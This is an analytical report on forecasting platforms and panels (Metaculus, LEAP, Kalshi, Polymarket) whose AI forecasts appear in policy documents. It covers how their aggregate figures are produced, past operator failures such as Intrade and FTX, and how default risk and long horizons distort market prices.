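# Integrity and counterparty risk of the forecasting platforms used in AI governance

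## The platforms, and where AI policy uses their forecasts

A forecasting platform is an organisation that collects probability forecasts from many people or computer programs and publishes one combined figure, called the aggregate forecast. This can be a market price, the median of forecasts submitted on a website, or a summary of a survey of chosen experts. The University of Iowa opened a small election market in 1988, and from 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast geopolitical events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened in 2015, followed by the trading platforms Polymarket in 2020 and Kalshi in 2021.

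AI is a good subject for these platforms because governments want to know when AI systems will reach a given ability and what harm they might do, and no dataset contains the answers. Writers on AI policy therefore quote the platforms' forecasts. How far a reader should trust a forecast depends on how the platform produces it and on whether the organisation behind the platform can keep its promises until the question is resolved.

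### Markets

On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, each of which usually pays $1 if a named event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract costs 43 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects 60 cents back on average and buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 30% sells. Trading slows when neither side sees enough profit to continue, and readers take the resulting price as a probability, so a price of 43 cents is read as 43%. The price reflects the views of the people still willing to trade, in proportion to the money they bring, and is not a computed average of opinions.

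Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and takes a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, both use an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Each platform has to choose which number to display. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, unless the gap is wider than ten cents, in which case it shows the price of the last trade. With a best bid of 41 cents and a best offer of 45, it displays 43%. With a bid of 20 and an offer of 60, it displays the last trade price, which may be days old. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which method produced it.

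Manifold uses play money, and a program is always ready to take the other side of a bet, so a user doesn't need to find another trader. Each market holds a pool of YES and NO shares. In the simplest case, the program keeps the product of the two counts constant and displays the percentage of shares that are NO as the probability of YES. If the pool starts with 100 of each, the probability is 50%. A user who bets 50 units on YES adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. This leaves 150 NO shares and about 67 YES shares, which raises the probability to 69%. In a pool 100 times larger, the same bet would raise it to 50.2%.

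### Forecasting websites

On Metaculus, people enter probabilities without staking anything, and the site scores them after the event. Scoring has to provide the incentive that money provides on a market, so such sites use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The oldest example is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and report r, your expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is smallest at r = 0.7.

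For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median. It keeps each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest (n = 1) to newest (n = N), and gives each the weight e^(√n − √N). The published figure is the probability with half the total weight on either side of it. Outliers affect a median less than a mean. But the weights favor recent forecasts so strongly that, with 100 forecasters, the newest dozen carry about half the total weight. This lets the figure follow the news, but it also means the figure rests on far fewer people than the forecaster count suggests.

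### Recruited panels

A panel's organisers choose who forecasts. The panel that matters most for AI policy is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

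The organisers invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. Of the 4,013 people in the full sampling frame, 280 took part. The other 59 of the 339 participants seem to have come mainly through referral. Compared with the people the institute set out to reach, participants were more likely to have ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI (28% against 14%), and less likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% against 18%).

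To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers until the panel matches the target group on age, experience, gender, education, continent, effective-altruist ties and lab employment, a technique pollsters call raking. They also give the four professions equal weight. The headline results barely change, which is somewhat reassuring, but raking can only fix imbalances in traits the organisers measured. It can't show whether the economists who took part think about AI differently from those who ignored the email.

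Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. On most numerical questions, each expert gives a best guess (the 50th percentile), a low value (the 25th) and a high value (the 75th). The headline figure is the weighted median of the best guesses, so it doesn't show how uncertain the experts are. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the headline figure is 18%, while the middle half of a distribution that pools every expert's uncertainty runs from 7% to 35%. For questions on broad scenarios, the institute uses averages so that the shares add up to 100%, and it has had to correct its description of one of those averages.

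Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the winning team in IARPA's tournament, maintains the list of superforecasters from which LEAP recruits. In the tournament, that team got its best results by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moving the average further from 50%. The reasoning is that if ten people each say 70% based on different evidence, their combined evidence supports more than 70%. LEAP does not make this last adjustment. The two organisations sometimes interpret the same responses differently. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog summary of one LEAP wave gave a very different account from the full report.

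RAND, the US policy research organisation, both uses and produces forecasts. According to *Powerful Predictions*, a forum post on forecasting in US policy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington ran a crowd-forecasting project called Foretell, which focused heavily on AI and later became part of a programme named INFER. RAND has since taken over INFER. INFER recruits more openly than LEAP, so it falls somewhere between an open website and a selected panel.

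### One figure, from question to policy page

LEAP's estimate that AI will use about 7% of US electricity in 2030 is a good one to trace because each step is public. The question was part of the panel's second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, with 277 experts answering, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report.

Respondents forecast the percentage of US electricity consumption that would go to training and deploying AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040. Outsiders can rarely tell what a given server is doing, so the question counts all electricity used by AI-specialised servers, whatever they run. Respondents saw a starting value of 1.0% for 2024, which was the institute's own estimate because no official statistic exists. They also saw published projections, including one of roughly 10% by 2030 from the research group Epoch AI. The question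 is to be resolved by the US Energy Information Administration, or by credible reports from similar bodies or peer-reviewed work. If there are none, the institute will decide with input from at least three experts.

The median expert answered 4% for 2027, 7% for 2030 and 12% for 2040. For 2030, the middle half of experts' best guesses ran from 5% to 10%, and the typical expert gave a range of 4.5% to 12%. Superforecasters were slightly lower, at 6%.

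In February 2026 the figure appeared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing the field has to an official scientific assessment. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisers, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides much of its secretariat. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, writes in the foreword that the team drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. The electricity figure is in a technical supplement on whether power supply will hold back AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it probably won't before the end of the decade.

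The supplement gives the figure as 7.4%, while the institute's own papers give 7%. Rounding is the most likely explanation, though a different way of combining the answers could also produce the gap. The supplement's omissions matter more than this difference. It gives no range, and it doesn't tell policymakers that the count covers a type of server rather than a type of use, or that the institute itself may end up judging the outcome. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all data centres together would use 9.5% to 15% of US electricity by the end of the decade, according to E&E News' *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. An AI share of 7% fits within that total, but the two figures measure different things, and a hurried reader could easily compare them directly.

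Bengio and colleagues also cite the panel's experts on the slow spread of self-driving cars and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The experts gave even odds that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The description of the benchmark again differs from the source. Murphy and colleagues liken the problems to ones a doctoral student might need days to solve, while Bengio and colleagues call them undergraduate-level. The experts made the forecast in the summer of 2025, when the best AI score on the benchmark was 19%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Forecasters on a live platform could have revised it since then, but the printed report keeps the original answer.

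The group of people involved is small. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-authored the LEAP paper, is a senior adviser to the safety report, and gave feedback on the RAND review described next.

### Other uses, and how much officials rely on them

In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review how people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The markets and the computing models centre on the 2030s, while a large expert survey has a median of 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Their summary uses Metaculus as its concrete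 example of crowd timelines, though the platform's detailed AGI criteria may not match what a reader means by the term. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so "prediction markets" in a policy document can refer to a platform where no one is betting.

LEAP's median expert gives another date for AGI, around 2050 if it arrives at all, and an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's own panellists agree that it has. A policy writer can therefore find a respectable source for an AGI date in almost any decade from the 2030s to the 2050s.

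Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to optimise around any one of these numbers. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They say one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts is that an official cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate the probability under different choices.

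LEAP has gone part of the way toward forecasts that can guide policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, it was 1% and 10%. These forecasts show how much the pace of AI progress matters, but no ministry controls that pace, and the forecasts don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

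The UK's Government Office for Science uses scenarios instead of forecasts in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The report describes five detailed futures, from a slowdown in which AI disrupts less than expected to a take-off in which misaligned systems pose severe risks, and treats the likelihood of each as out of scope. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. Scenarios also suit the report's practical purpose, which is to help departments stress-test policy. They assume no UK government intervention, whereas an ordinary forecast includes forecasters' guesses about what governments will do.

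The case against GO-Science's approach is that nobody can score a scenario. Murphy and colleagues insist on questions with fixed criteria because, without them, people with opposite views can each claim to have been right. An official who receives five futures without likelihoods also still has to decide how much money to spend on each, which means supplying the probabilities privately. The approach seems sufficient for testing whether a plan would fail, but it leaves officials to do the hardest part of dividing a budget themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed to both documents, so within about four months the British state both published quantified forecasts and declined to give any.

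The record in the United States is older and discouraging. The intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market alongside IARPA's tournament, and according to interviews about the two, their forecasts were used in roughly two finished pieces of analysis a year. The market has since closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start a new crowd-forecasting programme and feed its results into existing briefings. The need for such a proposal suggests that these briefings do not yet routinely use crowd forecasts.

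Metaculus has set up a Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. In an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal-policy site Lawfare, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss its forecast of a possible fall in total US employment by 2035 and how far the site's numbers diverge from official Bureau of Labor Statistics projections. The episode brings the forecasts to a policy audience, but it is publicity by Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, and not evidence that a department acted on them.

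Officials make little use of platform forecasts. The strongest case is a government-backed scientific report that quotes a panel on a few points, one of them in a technical supplement. None of these documents comes from a legislature, a regulator or an AI company, and none gives an example of a law, a budget or a model release that depended on a platform's forecast. Regulators appear mostly as the subject of forecasts. In the same LEAP wave on major risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The forecasts that officials do use come from panels. The documents show no use of real-money prices from Kalshi or Polymarket, except to the extent that RAND's general remark about prediction markets includes them.

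### What a platform can owe

In finance, counterparty risk is the risk that the other party to a deal fails to deliver. A forecasting platform can fail to deliver money or forecasts.

The familiar counterparty risk is financial. A trader who pays 43 cents for a contract is owed a dollar if the event happens, but depends on whoever holds that dollar until then to pay it. If the operator becomes insolvent, a trader who forecast correctly can be left with nothing. Manifold's users face this risk only in play money. LEAP's experts also have a small claim, to survey fees and prizes.

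Platforms have looser obligations to the people who use their forecasts. A government office that cites an aggregate forecast relies on the platform to keep the question running, keep enough capable people answering it, judge the outcome by the stated rule, and publish the result, but the office usually has no contract and can't sue. If the platform closes or quietly changes its panel, the office is left with a number that nobody updates or checks.

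When a prediction market collapses, both its traders and the readers of its forecasts are harmed. With a panel, nearly all of the exposure falls on readers. This is the main risk for official users of AI forecasts, because they rely on panels. LEAP's monthly surveys are due to run through 2028, but its electricity question covers 2030 and 2040, and the institute has named itself as the judge of last resort. If the institute closed in 2029, the 7.4% figure would stay in the safety report and nobody would be responsible for checking whether it was right.

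## Who holds the traders' money, and how operators have failed

A market on a question about 2030 needs someone to hold the traders' stakes until 2030. Suppose Anna buys a YES contract for 43 cents and Ben buys the matching NO for 57 cents. Together they have put up $1. Someone holds that dollar while the question is open, then pays it to Anna if the event happens or to Ben if it doesn't.

The amount held stays the same however often the contract changes hands. If Anna sells to Carla for 60 cents, Carla's money goes to Anna and Carla takes over Anna's claim. Whoever holds the money still has one dollar and owes one dollar. A fully funded market therefore can't lose money on a result, unlike a bookmaker, who can set bad odds and owe more than the bets brought in. If the market fails to pay, either somebody has moved the dollar, the bank holding it has failed, or the token it was held in has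 lost value.

The economist Sethi (2013), in *A Prediction Market Mystery*, explains that whoever holds traders' money must keep it in cash, insured deposits or safe dollar securities such as Treasury bills, and can't put it into risky assets or use it for salaries. Most of the failures below happened because an operator broke this rule where its customers couldn't see.

### Three places to keep the dollar

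In the simplest arrangement, the operator holds the money itself. It takes deposits into a bank account, tracks balances in its own database, and promises to keep customers' money separate from its own. The balance a trader sees on screen looks the same whether or not the money is still there.

Sporting Options, an English betting exchange that former City of London options traders founded in 2000, went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in November 2004. Within a month, the administrators found that it owed customers £3.6 million and had almost none of it. Its owners had allegedly been using customers' money to place bets that made the exchange look busier than it was. If so, the owners set some of the odds on the site themselves, and anyone who read those odds as a crowd's opinion was misled even before customers lost money.

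A clearing house is a separate, regulated company that becomes the counterparty to both traders once they agree a trade. Anna then has a claim on the clearing house, so she doesn't need to know whether Ben can pay his 57 cents. In traditional futures markets, customers also go through a broker called a futures commission merchant (FCM), which guarantees their debts to the clearing house.

Most prediction markets operate without brokers. According to the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Direct Clearing of Derivatives by Retail Participants* (2025), the clearing house always holds at least the full value of every contract, so there is no debt for a broker to guarantee. The agency first approved such a clearing house in 2004 and had registered ten by December 2025, three of them in 2024.

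Traders' money can still be lost if the bank holding it fails or if someone breaks the segregation rules. MF Global, a US derivatives broker subject to CFTC rules, collapsed after taking money from its clients' accounts. The rules also have a gap, because the CFTC's customer-protection requirements apply to brokers. CFTC staff acknowledge that a clearing house dealing directly with the public has to take on only some of a broker's duties.

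The remaining option is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds tokens and releases them by fixed rules. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* lists the steps. A user deposits collateral and gets one token for each possible outcome, so the dollar from Anna and Ben becomes one YES token and one NO token. Anyone who holds a full set can exchange it for the collateral. When the question is settled, the oracle (the procedure that records the outcome on the blockchain) reports the payout, and holders of the winning token redeem their tokens for it.

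This arrangement removes the temptation that brought down Sporting Options, at least if nobody has the power to change the program. Anyone can also look up the balance. But the collateral is a token, usually USDC, that is supposed to be worth a dollar, and traders depend on its issuer to keep it there. In March 2023 Circle, the US company that issues USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell as low as 87 cents during trading and didn't return to a dollar until 13 March, according to DIA, a company that publishes blockchain data. A trader who cashed out at the lowest price got 87 cents instead of a dollar for a correct forecast, even though the blockchain had worked as intended.

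Tokens moved from one blockchain to another also carry a risk, because a "bridged" token is a copy whose value depends on the original staying locked up on the other chain. According to DIA, a forged message between chains released about $292 million of unbacked rsETH tokens.

### Intrade

Intrade was a Dublin site that took bets on events such as elections and the choice of a new pope. It shut out US residents in November 2012 after the CFTC took action against it. On 10 March 2013 it stopped all trading, citing on its website "circumstances recently discovered" that might include financial irregularities. It also froze all payments to members, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Irish online betting site Intrade shuts down over ‘irregularities’* (2013).

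Intrade had promised customers the right safeguards. Sethi quotes its statement that it kept their funds in Irish bank accounts segregated from its own money, and that it would freeze enough in each trader's account to cover the possible loss. Writing the day after Intrade closed, he guessed that it had broken this promise. By then, an audit had found $2.6 million in suspicious payments, made in 2010 and 2011, to John Delaney, who had run the company and died on Everest in 2011. In April, after the closure, a director, Ronald Bernstein, announced that Intrade needed $700,000 immediately to avoid liquidation.

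Sethi had worried about whether the deposits were safe months earlier, when the US customers left. He thought the main danger was a collapse of the Irish banks, and gave little weight to the possibility that the operator would misuse the money. He was better informed than nearly anyone using the site, but he picked the wrong risk because outsiders can't check an operator's promises about its bank account.

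It is less clear what users got back than what they lost access to. By August 2014, Intrade had told them it was very unlikely to resume trading as before and planned to close all accounts and refund the money by the end of that year. Even customers repaid on that schedule could have waited 21 months.

Intrade closed every open contract at what it called fair market value as of 10 March, without waiting for the outcome. If a contract stood at 43 cents, the person holding YES was credited with 43 cents and the person holding NO with 57, whatever happened later. Traders who had spotted something the market had missed got no reward if the event proved them right. The price series ends on that date, and the last prices can be compared with what eventually happened only by someone who has them. Intrade undertook to keep its systems running so that the information survived, according to Dice's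 *Intrade Shuts Down Under Murky Circumstances* (2013). However, the company was about to run short of cash.

### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a market on the 2020 US presidential election as a sideline. Traders could buy a futures contract on Donald Trump, or tokens that paid out if he won or if he lost, and many borrowed heavily to do so. When the exchange collapsed two years later, its balance sheet still listed a token called TRUMPLOSE, which set off a conspiracy theory. CoinDesk dismissed the theory in *FTX’s TRUMPLOSE Token Isn’t Proof of an FTX-Democrat-Ukraine Conspiracy* (2022), explaining that the token was left over from the old market and no longer traded.

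FTX's collapse hit anyone who had money on the exchange, including a trader who had called the 2020 election correctly and left the winnings there, but it did not cut that election question short. On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, held a large amount of a token that FTX issued, which suggested that the two businesses' finances were entangled. Customers withdrew about $6 billion in 72 hours. FTX then halted withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy within days.

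Recovery was slow but eventually nearly complete. In 2024 FTX estimated that it owed creditors about $11.2 billion and would have between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion to distribute, according to Cheddar's timeline of the collapse. The repayment plan took effect on 3 January 2025, and the first $1.2 billion went to people with smaller claims on 18 February, 27 months after the freeze, BeInCrypto reported. Some creditors sold their claims instead of waiting. Large claims sold for roughly 10% of their value in November 2022 and for as much as 93% by March 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A customer who sold a $1,000 claim at the 10% price got $100, and the buyer stood to collect the rest. The bankruptcy also ended the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm that had paid for forecasting work.

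In 2022, an outside clearing house called LedgerX held all of Kalshi's customers' money, as Kalshi's *How are my deposits processed?* explains, and LedgerX belonged to FTX's US business. LedgerX's *Weekly Notification of Rule Amendments* (2022), filed with the CFTC five days after FTX's bankruptcy, removed its old trading name from the company's rulebooks. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy. By June 2024 it was trading as MIAX Derivatives Exchange, and it kept clearing Kalshi's contracts until Kalshi set up its own clearing house.

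This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same corporate group held customer money in two places. The money in the regulated, fully funded clearing house was still there afterwards, while billions of dollars were missing from the main exchange. Although it is only one case, it counts against a comparison that the campaign group Better Markets put to the CFTC, between direct clearing at prediction markets and FTX's 2022 plan to offer leveraged bitcoin trades without a broker. Borrowed money and an affiliated trading firm were dangerous at FTX, but the group's fully funded clearing without a broker held up.

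### PredictIt

PredictIt, a US political betting site, came close to shutting even though no money was missing. It opened in November 2014 with a not-for-profit educational purpose. For its first decade it operated without an ordinary exchange licence, under a no-action letter in which CFTC staff agreed not to recommend enforcement as long as the operator kept to certain conditions.

In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew the no-action letter under which PredictIt operated. The site's supporters fought the decision in court, and PredictIt survived. If it had closed, contracts on later events would have had to end before the outcomes were known, much as Intrade's did. Long-dated questions are the most exposed to this risk, and questions relevant to AI policy tend to be long-dated. A market on whether some capability will arrive by 2035 needs its operator to stay solvent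 and keep its legal permission for nine years. Few operators have lasted that long. New Zealand's iPredict, which a university part-owned, ran for just over eight years, from September 2008 to December 2016.

### Kalshi in late 2026

Kalshi now clears its trades through an affiliate, Kalshi Klear, which replaced LedgerX after the CFTC approved it. The exchange and its clearinghouse therefore have the same owner. Kalshi tells customers that it requires full cash collateral for every trade and keeps their money in a segregated US bank account that it can't use for other purposes. If a customer deposits USDC, Zero Hash converts it to dollars first (Zero Hash, 2024), so a fall in USDC's value like the one in March 2023 shouldn't affect balances already at Kalshi.

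Who holds the money also depends on which app the trader uses, even for the same contract. Some people trade Kalshi's contracts through a broker, which holds their deposits. For example, *Where Are My Funds Held?* explains that Underdog's own futures commission merchant (FCM) holds the funds of its customers who trade on Kalshi. If such a broker goes bankrupt, the commodity-broker provisions of US bankruptcy law determine who gets what.

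For a plain event contract, this looks fairly solid. The lawyer David Aron told O'Boyle (2026), in *The Other CFTC Consultation That Could Have A Big Impact*, that "the money has to be there before trading can happen." Kalshi's expansion into other products could change this. It already offers perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price with no expiry date, through an affiliated broker. In November 2026 its clearing house amended its rules to take on security futures and set up a framework for collateral other than cash, starting with US government debt. Kalshi assures customers in *Your Perpetuals Margin Account* that a loss on these products can never reduce their predictions balance, because the company keeps the accounts separate.

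That is true of the accounts, but less obviously true of the clearing house behind them. In their request for comment, CFTC staff worried about this kind of hybrid, in which one legal entity clears fully funded contracts for the public alongside leveraged products. They point out that a loss in one line of business can spread to the other through a default, through bankruptcy rules, or because the clearing house needs more resources to cover it. The National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body that brokers must join, told the CFTC it is unclear whether people who trade directly with such a clearing house or customers of its member brokers would be paid first if it failed. The association isn't neutral, since its members would gain from a rule that forced everyone to use a broker, but the legal question still seems fair.

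Then in September 2026 Kalshi asked the CFTC to allow margin on event contracts too. The change would let a few large traders post less than full collateral, according to *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026). The request leaves out sports, culture and "mentions" (bets on what somebody will say), according to *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026). Those exclusions wouldn't obviously cover a contract on AI.

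Suppose a fund buys a million YES contracts at 43 cents on margin. They would normally cost it $430,000, but it has to post only 30% of that, or $129,000. (The 30% is illustrative.) The NO buyers have put in their full $570,000. If the event doesn't happen, the clearing house owes the NO buyers $1 million but has only $699,000, about 70 cents for each dollar it owes. It has to get the other $301,000 from the fund or, if the fund can't pay, from reserves.

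Kalshi's general counsel, Richard Heaslip, argued in an earlier letter to the CFTC that the danger from margin is easy to overstate. He wrote that retail traders have small portfolios and usually want to close losing positions, that an exchange can liquidate those positions automatically, and that reserves used in a fixed order can absorb any remaining losses.

That argument doesn't apply well to the September request, which concerns a few large traders, not the retail public. By Heaslip's own account, professionals are the ones who prefer to hold losing positions. Automatic liquidation also works best when a price falls gradually, because the exchange can sell on the way down. An event contract can drop from 43 cents to zero on one announcement, such as a company cancelling a model release, leaving the exchange with no buyers.

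The quality of the reserves also matters. In late November 2026 the CFTC allowed some derivatives firms to count bitcoin, ether and stablecoins towards the financial resources they must keep (Jones, 2026, *CFTC Formalizes Event Contracts, Opens Door to Crypto Capital*). If a clearing house in Kalshi's position did this, its reserves could lose value in the same week that its leveraged traders defaulted.

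### Polymarket in late 2026

The larger of Polymarket's two systems, the international one, uses smart contracts. On 28 April 2026 it switched to its own collateral token, Polymarket USD (pUSD). When a user deposits USDC, a program moves it to a separate address called the vault, and the user receives the same amount of pUSD to trade with. On 2 October 2026, according to DIA, about $497 million of pUSD was in circulation and the vault held about $499 million. Polymarket publishes no auditor's opinion on these reserves, but anyone can compare the two amounts, which Intrade's customers could not do.

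Polymarket tells users that it "never takes possession of your funds." This description is generous, because traders still have to trust whoever holds the keys. DIA found that administrators can pause redemptions and that the token's owner can change its code after a 12-hour delay. The delay gives users time to leave if they dislike a change, but not if redemptions are already paused. There are good reasons to have both powers, since a pause can stop a thief. The vault is also a type of account designed for a single owner, so very few people may control nearly half a billion dollars.

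The bridge risk also remains. *Polymarket Replaces Bridged USDC Aiming for a U.S. Relaunch* (Chepkova, 2026) described the new token as a way to reduce it, but in October the vault held bridged USDC, and Polymarket's withdrawal instructions cover only that version. A trader's dollar therefore depends on Polymarket's code, the bridge, Circle, and Circle's banks. Unchained noted that the new design could also let Polymarket earn a yield on deposits. Investing them in Treasury bills would be harmless, but investing them in anything riskier would be much less so.

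Polymarket US, the smaller system, looks more like Kalshi. It operates under CFTC supervision with its own clearing house, requires full collateral, and has customers wire dollars to a custodian. Justin Hertzberg, who runs the clearing house, warned the CFTC that leverage adds risks that a fully funded market doesn't have. Gemini, a cryptocurrency company, clears its own event contracts through the same clearing house, so a failure there would stop both exchanges.

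Regulators have also begun to look at the trading businesses that some prediction markets run alongside their apps, according to Yang's *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* (September 2026). An in-house trader can be useful because it ensures there is always someone to trade with. But FTX had the same arrangement with Alameda, and this structure also makes the operator a participant in the market whose prices it publishes.

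If Polymarket failed, its price history would remain available because its international trades are on a public blockchain. Its open questions might also survive if the oracle kept working and nobody had paused redemptions. If Kalshi failed, its customers would probably have a better claim to their money than Polymarket's, because they have the protection of a regulator and a bankruptcy code. But Kalshi controls its own open questions and past prices, as Intrade did.

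## How default risk and long waits distort prices

Suppose a market asks whether some AI event will happen by the end of 2030, four years from now. The true chance is 2%, and the contract trades at 15 cents. Correcting the price means buying NO at 85 cents. On average that returns 98 cents in 2030, a gain of about 3.6% a year. If government debt pays 4%, a trader who knows the right answer does better by buying the debt, and also avoids the risk that the operator defaults. So the price stays at 15 cents without any manipulation, and a reader takes it for a 15% chance.

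### The range that nobody gains by correcting

How wrong the price can get depends on what a promise of $1, payable in T years, is worth today. Take a trader who cares only about average returns and holds the contract until it pays out. Let r be the yearly interest she could earn elsewhere, h the chance each year that the operator fails, and R the share of each dollar owed that customers recover after a failure. The operator survives all T years with probability (1 − h)^T and pays in full. Otherwise it pays R, and for simplicity the money arrives on the original date. Discounting for the wait gives the promise's value, D:

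D = [(1 − h)^T + (1 − (1 − h)^T) × R] ÷ (1 + r)^T

If the event has true probability p, a YES contract is worth pD, so buying YES is profitable only when the YES price is below pD. A NO contract is worth (1 − p)D and costs $1 minus the YES price, so buying NO is profitable only when the YES price is above 1 − (1 − p)D. Between those limits, a trader who knows p gains nothing by moving the price.

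Now put in p = 2%, T = 4, r = 4%, h = 2% and R = 0.5. The operator lasts four years with probability 92.2%, so the promise pays 96.1 cents on average, and the wait cuts its value today to 82.2 cents. YES is then worth 1.6 cents and NO 80.5 cents. The quoted price can therefore sit anywhere from about 1.6% to about 20%. (The failure and recovery figures are illustrative, not estimates for any platform.)

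Most of that width comes from the wait. If the platform pays the full market rate on open positions, only the failure risk remains and the upper end falls to about 6%. For the same 2% event, the range changes with the horizon like this:

| Years to payout | No interest on positions | Full market rate on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% to 6.7% | 2.0% to 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% to 19.5% | 1.9% to 5.8% |
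| 9 | 1.3% to 36.9% | 1.8% to 10.1% |

The range is 1 − D wide, whatever the true probability. For a 50% event four years out, it runs from 41% to 59%, which is wide but usable. For rare events, the range is much wider than the probability itself. The LEAP panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. On a four-year market without interest, the upper limits for those figures would be 17.9% and 18.7%, so a reader couldn't tell from the price which was right.

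Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived equivalent limits from the trader's side. For a given price, their no-trade region is the set of beliefs at which trading is not worthwhile.

Where the price settles within the range depends on who is trading. Someone who believes our 2% event has a 30% chance will pay up to 24.6 cents for YES, and better-informed traders have no reason to buy NO until the YES price passes 19.5 cents. They also need far more money, since at a YES price of 2 cents a NO buyer puts up 98 cents for every 2 cents a YES buyer risks. A trader who can sell early has a better chance of profiting from a mispricing, because she may only have to wait until others come round to her view, but she is then betting on other traders' behaviour as well as on the event.

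### Evidence from real and simulated markets

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, with about half a million transactions. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. Prices were biased towards 50%, as the model predicts, and the bias was strongest more than 100 days before expiry. Contrary to the model, people also bought contracts at prices above a ceiling set by the discount rate. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed the gamble or wanted to use the price to send a signal.

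A purer case comes from Polymarket, where NO on the question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that a NO buyer earned about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price is consistent with near certainty that the answer was NO.

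They then measured this discount across the platform. They took contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week without a large later reversal, and treated the highest prices at each waiting time as the price of a nearly certain dollar. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest", compared with about 5% in the worked example above. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the longer they had to run, and dividing prices by the discount removed 48% to 88% of that tendency. The result held when they estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to another.

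Some of those contracts weren't quite certain, which would make the measured discount too large. The correction also improved overall accuracy, measured by Brier score, by less than 1%, even for markets more than 180 days from settlement. The distortion matters most to someone who reads a 4-cent price as a 4% chance, and readers worried about AI catastrophe are looking at prices that low.

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. Every trader saw 200 random draws from the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, and could put unused cash into a safe asset or a stock-like one. When positions earned no interest, lengthening the wait from four days to two years raised the average pricing error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, whereas theory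 had predicted a distortion of about 6 points. The share of wealth that traders kept in the market fell from 75% to 17%.

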